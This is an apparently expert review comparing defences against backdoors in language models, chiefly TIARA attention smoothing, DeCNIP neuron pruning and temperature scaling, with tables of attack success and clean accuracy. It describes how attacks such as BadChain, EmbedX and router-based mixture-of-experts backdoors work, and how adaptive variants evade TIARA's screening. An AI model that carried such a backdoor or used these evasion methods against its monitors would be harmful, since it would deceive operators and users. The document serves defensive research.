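Attention may not be the best place to intervene if, as Li and Kim found, the MLP blocks store the link between trigger and behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, which weakens individual neurons in those blocks. It is designed for backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests.

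DeCNIP first searches for a string that acts like the trigger, starting from three exclamation marks and swapping tokens until the model responds to a harmful request much as it does to a harmless one. The strings it finds look like gibberish and have little in common with the real triggers, but they work almost as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string. It selects neurons whose activation rises far above normal or changes sign, and multiplies their weights by a small damping factor.

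The intervention affects about 0.1% of neurons. Across five models and four attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 65.2% to 2.9%, and the models kept about 97% of their scores on conversation, coding and instruction-following tests. With the real triggers, the ASR was 2.5%. PURE, adapted for chat models, left the ASR at 31.8%.

A damping factor of 1 leaves the backdoor intact, while values close to 0 make ordinary performance collapse. Li, Han and colleagues recommend 0.1 but list 0.01 in their settings, so it isn't clear which value produced the main results.

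DeCNIP's success doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and Kim's evidence that local repairs fail, since DeCNIP picks a few neurons in every layer. But its search may also find strings that would make any chat model comply, backdoored or not. If so, the neurons it damps might belong to a general mechanism for treating a request as harmless, which this kind of backdoor exploits. A backdoor that plants wrong answers to mathematics problems wouldn't use that mechanism, and DeCNIP's search wouldn't target such a backdoor.

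### What each defence requires

| Defence | Selects | Access and data needed | Clean performance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA | Attention rows | Reads and rewrites attention on every prompt; 500 clean examples | 85.4% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 11.5% |
| HeadAlign | Heads | Gradients and fine-tuning; a few clean examples and a triggered input | 82.5% → 82.1% | 82.9% → 24.0% |
| PURE | Heads | Weights and fine-tuning; clean task data | 82.5% → 79.8% | 82.9% → 38.4% |
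| X-GRAAD | Words | Attention and gradients on every input; clean validation set | 93.0% → 91.5% | 100% → 1.2% |
| PurMM | Image tokens | Reads attention and edits the image tokens; a second answer each time | 87.3% → 84.6% | 99.6% → 0.8% |
| DeCNIP | Neurons | Gradients and a single edit of the weights; 50 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts | about 97% of scores kept | 65.2% → 2.9% |

The rows come from different models, attacks and tasks, so the table can't rank the defences. But PURE and HeadAlign were evaluated on the same test, and HeadAlign did better on both measures.

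For an operator who can't retrain the model, the access column matters more, and it rules out HeadAlign and PURE. X-GRAAD needs no training, but Das and colleagues built and tested it on classifiers, and when Fan and colleagues ran it on generative models, it left an ASR of 20.8%. PurMM works only on images. For a text chatbot, that leaves TIARA and DeCNIP. TIARA adds computation to every prompt, but DeCNIP, which adds none after the edit, covers only backdoors that unlock harmful answers.

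## At equal clean accuracy, does selective intervention beat temperature scaling?

Uniform temperature scaling needs no suspicion scores and hardly slows the model, so TIARA is worth its extra complexity only if it stops more attacks for the same loss of clean accuracy. Fan and colleagues tested this in the revised version of their preprint. They tuned two kinds of temperature scaling to match TIARA, once on clean accuracy and once on attack success rate (ASR), and TIARA did much better in both comparisons. However, they also designed TIARA, and the experiment covers only one attack on one model.

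### The matched experiment

The experiment used the BadChain attack on Llama-3-8B with questions from GSM8K. BadChain teaches the model a false reasoning step, which for GSM8K can be a made-up "zero-sum principle" that leads to the attacker's wrong number. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered problems, and the model solved 81.7% of ordinary ones.

Global temperature scaling is also called uniform scaling. Risk-gated temperature scaling flattens a row more when its suspicion score is high. TIARA also uses these scores, but it separately controls the row's shape (how the content tokens share their weight) and its mass (their total share of the row's weight).

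| Defence | ASR at about 80.5% accuracy | Accuracy at about 11% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature scaling | 37.8% | 71.6% |
| Risk-gated temperature scaling | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| TIARA | 10.5% | 80.5% |

At the same clean accuracy, the attack succeeded 3.6 times as often under global temperature scaling as under TIARA. Making global scaling as secure as TIARA lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.2 points for TIARA.

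The comparison at matched accuracy would leave some doubt on its own, because a small error in the match could account for much of global scaling's deficit if the curve is still steep at 80.5%. Global scaling's ASR fell 60.6 points over the first 1.2 points of lost accuracy, or about 50 points of ASR per point of accuracy, but only about 27 points over the next 8.9. The comparison at matched ASR largely removes this doubt. Global scaling is 8.9 points less accurate than TIARA in that comparison, and sampling error on 1,319 questions would explain a gap of only about 3 points.

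Both columns contain the same TIARA result, so the experiment gives one point on TIARA's curve and two on each rival's. TIARA beats both rivals at their stronger settings, but the experiment doesn't show which method is best for an operator who will accept a loss of only 0.6 points. Switching TIARA on for a random half of requests would meet that limit with an ASR of about 54%. A gentler global factor might do better or worse.

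### Gating and shape-and-mass control

Gating accounts for 18.5 points of the 27.3-point ASR gain over global scaling, and shape-and-mass control accounts for the other 8.8. If each ASR figure comes from 1,319 triggered problems, the 95% margins on these two gains are about 3.4 and 2.7 points, so neither is likely to be noise.

At equal clean accuracy, gating lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 37.8% to 19.3%, and shape-and-mass control lowers it further to 10.5%. Gating's reduction is about twice as large in percentage points, but each step roughly halves the number of successful attacks. At equal ASR, shape-and-mass control contributes more, recovering 5.1 points of accuracy compared with 3.8 for gating. Whether gating provides most of the benefit therefore depends on whether clean accuracy or ASR is held equal.

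Fan and colleagues justify the mass control with a formula. Let $a$ be the original row and $a'$ the rebuilt one, $p$ and $q$ the shares of content weight before and after smoothing, and $m$ and $\rho$ the content tokens' total weight before and after. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a' \,\|\, a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\rho)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(m)\big) + \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(m)$ is the two-way split of the row into a share $m$ for content tokens and $1-m$ for structural ones. If the total stays the same, $\rho = m$, the first term vanishes and the change to the whole row is $m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. When content tokens hold a tenth of the row, even a drastic change to their shape counts for only a tenth as much. Raising their total weight makes the correction larger, though not always better, since the trigger's own weight can rise too. The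 8.8-point gain suggests that the step helps overall against BadChain, though it doesn't separate shape from mass.

The 8.8 points are also less certain than the 18.5. If gated scaling inherited thresholds that suited TIARA, thresholds chosen for plain scaling might narrow the gap. The split of the 27.3 points also depends on the order in which the parts are added, so it could change if global scaling received the shape-and-mass control before the gates.

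### The same results as a single rating

The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which weights a point of ASR and a point of accuracy equally, makes these differences much harder to see. The preprint doesn't use it, but the matched results give these values:

| Defence and match | Accuracy lost | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global scaling, matched on accuracy | 1.2 points | 37.8% | 0.80 |
| Global scaling, matched on ASR | 10.1 points | about 11% | 0.89 |
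| Gated scaling, matched on accuracy | 1.3 points | 19.3% | 0.89 |
| Gated scaling, matched on ASR | 6.3 points | about 11% | 0.91 |
| TIARA | 1.2 points | 10.5% | 0.93 |

Global scaling scores 0.80 or 0.89 depending only on its strength. That difference is more than twice the gap between TIARA and global scaling at its stronger setting. A paper that ran global scaling at the strong setting and gated scaling at the mild one would report a tie at 0.89, even though gated scaling loses 13 correct answers per 1,000 ordinary questions and global scaling loses 101.

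### Does it matter which rows are flattened?

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the suspicion score identifies the right rows by flattening different rows under the same intervention budget. Flattening the high-risk rows left an ASR of 10.6%, compared with 61.4% for randomly chosen rows and 87.6% for low-risk rows.

This is good evidence that TIARA's benefit comes from where it intervenes, because the amount of intervention is the same each time. The test doesn't replace the comparison at matched clean accuracy, though, because intervening on random rows might damage ordinary answers more or less than intervening on high-risk ones. In the first version of the preprint, random smoothing preserved accuracy but missed the trigger, which suggests that its weakness is security.

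Intervening on random rows still lowered the attack success rate by 37 points from 98.4%. Either the budget was large enough for a random choice to include many suspicious rows, or the backdoor also depends on rows that look ordinary. If it does, an attacker might be able to make the backdoor depend more on those rows.

### What happens when parts of the defence are removed?

The first version of the preprint, which calls the defence TIGS, reports an experiment that removes one part of the defence at a time, in the same setting as the matched experiment. The last column of the next table gives an estimated ASR for risk-gated temperature scaling at the same accuracy, linearly interpolated between its two matched results.

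| Part removed | Accuracy | ASR | Gated scaling at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full TIGS) | 80.5% | 10.5% | about 19% |
| Averaging of the highest row scores | 79.5% | 16.7% | about 18% |
| Paired head and row gates | 78.2% | 15.1% | about 16% |
| Restriction to content tokens | 77.8% | 14.2% | about 15% |
| Power smoothing | 76.5% | 13.5% | about 13% |
| Controlled rebuilding of the row | 73.2% | 10.9% | outside the measured range |

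Every reduced version of TIGS was worse than the full version on both measures, and the same was true on UltraChat and HH-RLHF. Full TIGS is therefore better than each reduced version at the settings tested, even though the experiment didn't match them on accuracy.

Without matching clean accuracy, though, the results don't show which part matters most. Averaging the highest scores has the largest effect on ASR (6.2 points) but the smallest on accuracy (1.0 point), while controlled rebuilding has the largest effect on accuracy (7.3 points) and almost none on ASR (0.4 points). Four of the reduced versions also lie within about a point of the line for gated scaling, so much of the difference between them could come from how strongly each one intervenes. This is a rough check, because the line joins only two points and the figures come from two versions of the preprint. To measure each part's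 contribution, a researcher would have to retune every reduced version to 80.5% accuracy and compare the ASRs again.

Other experiments in the first version varied where and when TIGS acts. Smoothing only one early or one late layer had a negligible effect. Single layers in the middle of the model did better, but none was enough alone, and smoothing every layer from the first to a chosen depth worked best. Applying TIGS only while the model writes its answer left an ASR of 88.5%, compared with 10.5% when applying it only while the model reads the prompt. The former also gave lower accuracy (78.5%) and added more delay (34.5%). The backdoor therefore seems to act mostly before the first word of the answer, at least for this attack.

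### How secure is the result?

The matched experiment covers one of the study's four attacks, one of its three model families and one of its three tasks. The choice of BadChain was also favourable to TIGS, because Fan and colleagues note in the first version that TIGS's advantage over rival inference-time defences was clearest against that attack. Its lead over temperature scaling might be smaller against the others. On GSM8K, for example, under VPI, an attack triggered by a situation or style, Defensive Demonstrations had an ASR half a point lower than TIGS but was 1.9 points less accurate.

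An operator who uses global scaling has to choose its factor. Matching on accuracy takes only clean questions, so an operator could repeat that procedure and would end up with an ASR of something like 37.8%. Matching on ASR requires triggered prompts, so an operator couldn't find the setting that gives equal security, where accuracy is 71.6%.

The two matches also depend on how finely the researchers varied the temperature, and on whether they chose it on questions separate from those in the final score. Readers can check both points in the temperature sweeps in the preprint's appendix. A coarse grid might miss a better factor for global scaling, but only a large miss could account for a gap of 27 points.

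At equal clean accuracy, TIARA is still slower than global temperature scaling, which can run in the fast combined attention routine that most operators would use. TIARA takes 23.3% longer than a model using that routine. The 12.9% delay usually quoted for TIARA is relative to a model that computes attention in the same slower, step-by-step way, so 23.3% is the fairer figure here. Almost all of the extra work happens while the model reads the prompt. The wait for the first token nearly triples (a 196.5% increase), while the speed of writing changes by less than 1%. Users would therefore notice the delay more with a short reply than with a long essay.

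### What changed between the two versions of the preprint?

The first version rejected global smoothing for its loss of utility, but it didn't compare the defences at matched clean accuracy. The revised figures show that this loss depends on the setting. Global scaling can reach about 80.5% accuracy, the same as TIARA, but its drawback at that setting is an ASR of 37.8%.

The versions also differ on whether the defence needs clean data. The first version says that TIGS needs no clean calibration, and that one set of settings works for every model. In the revised version, Fan and colleagues choose separate settings for each model family from 500 clean prompts: 200 from GSM8K, 150 from UltraChat and 150 from HH-RLHF. The search covers:

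- how many of a head's highest row scores to average (3 to 7)
- how many layers to treat (from the first half to the first three quarters)
- the suspicion thresholds (between the 90th and 99th percentiles)
- the strengths of the gates and of the flattening

The search uses clean utility, selectivity and delay, not the ASR. This makes the matched result more credible, since nobody tuned TIARA's settings directly against BadChain. Some knowledge of the attacks may still have carried over, because the search range of 3 to 7 is centred on 5, the first version's default, which that version supported with experiments that included attack results. The revised version makes only the narrower and more accurate claim that TIARA needs no clean reference data once it is running.

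TIARA's matched result, 10.5% ASR and 80.5% accuracy, is identical to the first version's result for TIGS in the same setting, despite the new way of choosing settings. The search may have arrived at the old settings. The scores also varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs in the first version, so chance could produce the same figures again. Other measurements did change. The median tail risk of successful attacks fell from 7.34 to 6.91, and the average ASR on Llama-3-8B rose for several defences:

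| Defence | Average ASR on Llama-3-8B, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| W2SDefense | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| TIGS / TIARA | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Defensive Demonstrations | 14.1% | 15.0% |

The first column averages the twelve combinations of attack and task in the first version's main results. All three defences did slightly worse in the revised version but kept the same order, so TIARA's advantage over Defensive Demonstrations didn't come from the revision.

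### The main comparison is still unmatched

Nobody tuned the nine other defences in the preprint's headline results to TIARA's accuracy or ASR. Each one ran at a single setting.

In the first version's BadChain results on GSM8K, four of the rival defences happen to have accuracies close to 80.5%, which gives a rough idea of where temperature scaling would rank among them.

| Defence | Accuracy | ASR |
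|---|---|---|
| TIARA | 80.5% | 10.5% |
| W2SDefense | 80.1% | 11.6% |
| CROW | 79.7% | 16.0% |
| Risk-gated temperature scaling | 80.4% | 19.3% |
| LLMBD | 80.5% | 22.2% |
| Defensive Demonstrations | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| Global temperature scaling | about 80.5% | 37.8% |

The table mixes figures from both versions, but the undefended model has the same ASR in each and nearly the same accuracy (81.8% and 81.7%). Gated temperature scaling without the rest of TIARA has a lower ASR than the two defences that reword or extend the prompt. Global scaling has the highest ASR of all.

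TIARA's lead over W2SDefense is 1.1 points of ASR and 0.4 points of accuracy. W2SDefense's results varied between runs by 1.5 and 1.3 points respectively, so this lead could be noise. This experiment gives no clear reason to prefer TIARA if an operator has 10,000 clean examples and can retrain the model. For operators who can't change the weights, TIARA has a clear lead in this setting over every alternative in the table.

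### Evidence from other conditional interventions

All the evidence so far comes from the TIARA team, but researchers have studied a similar question for activation steering, which adds to or transforms a model's internal vectors as it answers to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A uniform version does this for every input, while a conditional version does it only, or mostly, for inputs that seem to need it.

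*FineSteer* (2026) compares uniform and conditional steering as defences against jailbreaks and concludes that conditional steering is necessary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 87% of GSM8K problems without steering. With uniform methods, it solved 16% (BiPO) and 74% (TruthFlow). With conditional methods, it solved 89% (FineSteer) and 91% (AlphaSteer).

These figures measure only utility, so they can't show which method is safer at equal utility. BiPO at a lower strength might keep most of the model's ability, and a matched comparison would show how many jailbreaks then succeeded. Settings matter a lot too. Two variants of AlphaSteer, both conditional, answered 60.0% and 88.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The four methods also differ in ways other than whether they are conditional.

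Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) ran a better-designed test in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. They added a component to existing steering methods that sets the strength separately for each token, which changes when and how strongly a method acts but not the underlying technique. They report that this consistently improves the frontier between reducing toxic text and preserving utility. Comparing frontiers matches the methods at many levels of utility, so the result supports the idea that conditional intervention can beat uniform intervention at equal utility.

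Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' result on toxic text is weaker evidence about backdoors. Someone trying to reduce toxic text knows what it looks like and can build a detector for it, whereas an operator looking for an unknown backdoor has only indirect signs, such as concentrated attention. The researchers were also testing their own method.

The closest independent evidence on backdoors is Jiang and colleagues' test of PurMM on images. Blanking suspicious image tokens reduced clean accuracy by almost the same amount as blanking random ones, but only blanking the suspicious ones stopped the attack. However, random blanking is a much weaker baseline than temperature scaling, and a black-square trigger is easier to locate than a trigger based on writing style.

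## Does the result hold for other models, longer inputs and attackers who know the defence?

TIARA clearly beat temperature scaling at equal clean accuracy in a single setting, the BadChain attack on Llama-3-8B with short GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues also tested TIARA on other models, other attacks, long prompts and attacks designed to evade it. They didn't run temperature scaling in any of those tests, so we don't know how the two defences would rank under those conditions. The tests show how far TIARA's operating point moves when conditions change, and some of those changes should affect temperature scaling too.

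### Other attacks and tasks

This defence does unusually well against BadChain on GSM8K. The first version of the preprint compares TIGS, the earlier form of TIARA, with six other defences on Llama-3-8B in twelve combinations of attack and task. TIGS had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) only for BadChain on GSM8K. W2SDefense had a lower ASR than TIGS in ten combinations, including BadChain on UltraChat (3.1%, compared with 6.5%). W2SDefense retrains the model, so it is a much stronger baseline than temperature scaling. But if TIGS's rank depends this much on the attack and task, its 27-point lead over global scaling may also shrink elsewhere.

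The next table gives the ASR remaining on GSM8K after TIGS for each attack and model, as reported in the first version. EmbedX hides its trigger in the numerical vectors that represent pieces of words. The last two rows give TIARA's results over all attacks and tasks, from the revised version.

| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-MoE-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 9.6% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
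| VPI | 4.2% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| BadChain | 10.5% | 19.8% | 11.5% |
| EmbedX | 14.0% | 20.5% | 15.2% |
| Average ASR, revised version | 10.6% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Largest loss of clean utility, revised version | 2.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |

EmbedX was the hardest attack to stop on all three models and on the four larger ones that Fan and colleagues tried. TIGS could still detect it. On Llama-3-8B, the suspicion scores separated successful EmbedX attacks from ordinary prompts more clearly than they did for VPI, which was the easiest attack to stop. A strong signal in the attention rows evidently doesn't guarantee that flattening them will disable the backdoor.

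Going by their descriptions, none of the four attacks is clean-label. This matters because a defence that stops dirty-label backdoors can fail on clean-label ones, as Zeng and colleagues found with BEEAR. CROW showed the same pattern, and the defence DeCE was mediocre against both, with attack success rates of 59.9% and 63.3%.

One study examined the 60 internal features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. With dirty-label attacks, about half of these features became active only when the poisoned model read the trigger. With clean-label attacks, only about a fifth did, and around 40% were features that ordinary text also activates. Suppressing these shared features is likely to damage ordinary answers, so the trade-off between attack success and accuracy may be worse for clean-label backdoors.

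The result could also depend on the type of text. TIARA ignores punctuation when it scores a row, which Fan and colleagues say suits ordinary prose. They expect it to flag harmless rows more often in program code, where a bracket can carry a lot of meaning.

### Why reasoning models are harder

TIARA did worst on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ASR and the loss of clean utility were both highest there, so a different strength setting alone can't explain the gap.

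One likely cause is that ordinary attention in these models is already more concentrated. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps in a model's reasoning matter most, found many heads that focus on particular sentences, and these sentences received more attention in the reasoning model than in its base model. TIARA can't distinguish these attention rows from ones captured by a trigger, so it may flatten attention that the reasoning depends on.

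The timing experiments fit this explanation. By default, TIGS acts only while the model reads the prompt. Fan and colleagues extended it into the answer on the reasoning model, under BadChain:

| When TIGS acts | ASR | Clean accuracy | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.1% | 88.6% | none |
| While reading the prompt | 19.8% | 84.8% | 13.2% |
| Prompt and first 32 tokens of the answer | 12.5% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
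| Prompt and whole answer | 11.2% | 75.4% | 43.5% |

Covering the whole answer instead of only the prompt lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 0.9 points on Llama-3-8B. Extending the defence to just the first 32 tokens of the answer lowers ASR by 7.3 points and accuracy by 3.2 points, which is reasonable for an operator who fears the attack. Covering the rest of the answer lowers ASR by another 1.3 points and accuracy by another 6.2 points.

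Model size also moves the operating point. The first version used one set of settings for every model. Averaged over the four attacks, these were the results on GSM8K:

| Family | Smaller model: ASR, accuracy lost | Largest model: ASR, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B, 70B) | 9.6%, 2.0 points | 11.4%, 0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B, 70B) | 15.3%, 3.8 points | 16.9%, 1.7 points |
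| Qwen3-MoE (30B, 80B) | 9.6%, 3.5 points | 11.4%, 1.0 points |

In every family, the larger model lost less accuracy and the attack succeeded slightly more often. A weaker defence setting would have the same effect, so these figures don't show whether backdoors in large models are harder to stop or whether the fixed settings have less effect on those models. Tuning the defence to cause the same loss of accuracy in each model would distinguish these explanations. The temperature that matched TIARA on Llama-3-8B may not match it on a 70B model.

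### Longer prompts

GSM8K questions are a few sentences long, while many real prompts contain whole documents. Fan and colleagues put up to about 32,000 tokens of harmless text in front of the task and measured TIARA again under BadChain.

| | 512 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 82.0% | 76.8% |
| Clean accuracy with TIARA | 80.7% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy lost to the defence | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |
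| Harmless rows wrongly flagged | 0.55% | 6.20% |

With TIARA on, accuracy fell by 9.5 points from short prompts to long ones. The model gets worse at long prompts even without a defence, which accounts for 5.2 of these points. The other 4.3 come from TIARA, whose own accuracy loss more than quadrupled from 1.3 points. The ASR also rose, from 10.5% to 18.4%. An operator would have to weaken the defence to get the loss back to 1.3 points, which would presumably raise the ASR further.

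Part of the problem is that a row's suspicion score grows with its length, so a threshold that suits short prompts flags many more rows in long prompts. In a layer with 32 heads, the flagged shares in the table amount to about 90 harmless rows at 512 tokens and about 63,000 at 32,000 tokens.

Uniform temperature scaling has no threshold that can drift, but the same factor takes more weight from useful words in a long attention row than in a short one. Theory also suggests that the right temperature depends on length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which attention becomes more uniform as the input grows, until the tokens' vectors bunch together. To prevent this, the model has to multiply its attention scores by a factor that grows like $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Some long-context models,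 including Qwen, already apply such a factor.

*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that no single law for scaling attention scores with input length fits every case, because the right factor depends on how many tokens in a row of the attention matrix score close to the top one. Earlier analyses gave growth rates between $(\log n)^{1/2}$ and $(\log n)^2$ for an input of $n$ tokens. Going from 512 to 32,000 tokens, those rates imply scores 1.3 to 2.8 times as large, whereas a backdoor defence makes the scores smaller.

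Neither paper tested backdoors, but their results suggest that it is risky to choose a temperature on arithmetic questions and then use it on contracts. Both defences need calibrating on clean prompts of the length the operator expects, and a service with very mixed prompts may need several settings. It is not known how far each defence's ASR would rise after recalibration.

TIARA's added delay also grows with the prompt, from 7.8% at the shortest length tested to 40.3% at the longest. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, each head's attention matrix has $n$ rows, and the average row covers about $n/2$ tokens, so the number of weights TIARA has to examine grows with the square of the length. A prompt of 32,000 tokens has about 3,900 times as many attention weights as one of 512, but the MLP blocks do only 62.5 times as much work.

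Memory may become a bigger obstacle than time. Storing all the attention weights for a 32,000-token prompt at two bytes each would take about 66 gigabytes for one layer with 32 heads. Uniform scaling can use fast attention routines that avoid storing these weights. TIARA has to read them, so an operator would need to process a long prompt in blocks. A comparison at equal accuracy on long prompts should therefore report delay and memory at the same prompt length.

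### A backdoor outside attention

TIARA can only change what passes through attention. Fan and colleagues tested this limit on Qwen3-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several alternative MLP blocks (experts) and a small router that selects which of them process each token. They placed a backdoor in the router and one of the experts. The attack succeeded 97.8% of the time without a defence and 64.2% of the time with TIARA.

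An ordinary BadEdit backdoor in the same model fell from 95.4% to 11.5%. (Another table in the first version gives 5.4% for what seems to be the same test, so one of the figures is probably a mistake, but the contrast is large either way.)

Flattening attention helped indirectly by changing the vector that reached the router. In about a third of the attacks, the router then sent the trigger to a harmless expert. In the rest, enough of the trigger's signal survived for the attack to work. TIARA keeps the order of the content weights and never removes a token completely, which protects ordinary answers but leaves a trace of the trigger that later parts of the model can detect. Fan and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models need defences that act on the router itself.

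Such attacks are relevant beyond testing one defence, since *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes a separate attack through expert routing that reached high success rates while preserving clean performance. Like TIARA, uniform temperature scaling acts only on attention, so it probably has the same weakness. Whether it disrupts the signal more or less than TIARA would need to be tested at the same clean accuracy.

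### Attackers who know the defence

Fan and colleagues also built variants of BadChain to evade TIARA's screening. In the revised version, the defended ASR was 15.3% and 26.6% for the weaker variants and up to 62.4% for the strongest. The first version gives similar figures and also records what each variant did to the model without a defence:

| Variant | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | ASR with TIGS | ASR with TIGS as a share of ASR without |
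|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadChain | 81.8% | 98.4% | 10.5% | 11% |
| Mild evasion | 79.5% | 94.2% | 15.2% | 16% |
| Moderate evasion | 76.2% | 86.5% | 28.4% | 33% |
| Strong evasion | 71.5% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 91% |
| Extreme evasion | 61.2% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 100% |

Under strong evasion, the defence has almost no effect. However, the attack is also much less reliable, and the model fails about 136 more of the 1,319 ordinary problems than it did with the standard backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that an owner would notice an attack that severely reduces clean accuracy.

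A fair test therefore has to hold the attacker's clean accuracy equal as well as the defender's. The researcher can allow each attack a fixed loss of accuracy, measured before any defence is applied, and report the highest defended ASR among the variants that stay within it. The same defence can look strong or nearly useless depending on this allowance. In the table, the defended ASR is 15.2% with an allowance of 3 points below ordinary BadChain, 28.4% with 6 points and 62.4% with 11 points.

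How much clean accuracy an attacker can realistically give up depends on what the owner can compare the model with. A company that fine-tuned its own model knows roughly how it should score and would notice a ten-point drop. An operator who downloaded a stranger's model may have nothing to compare it with. Mild evasion lowers clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, or 30 questions, which an owner could easily attribute to the fine-tuning.

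Backdoors can also lower accuracy without any attempt at evasion, and testers shouldn't attribute that loss to the defence. *Critical-CoT* found that backdoored models had nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without its defence, so the attack had caused the loss. This is another reason to set a defence's accuracy target as a maximum drop from the undefended model's score, which is only 71.5% for the strong variant.

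Fan and colleagues describe the experiment as one illustrative stress test. A determined attacker would keep searching for variants that hide equally well but reduce accuracy less, so the accuracy losses in the table may be larger than evasion requires.

Uniform temperature scaling flattens every row, so it has no suspicion score to evade. The variants built against TIARA might do no better against it than ordinary BadChain, and could do worse. But an attacker who knew the operator used uniform scaling would build a different attack. A useful ranking would require attacks adapted to each defence separately, with the same allowance of clean accuracy and the same number of attempts.
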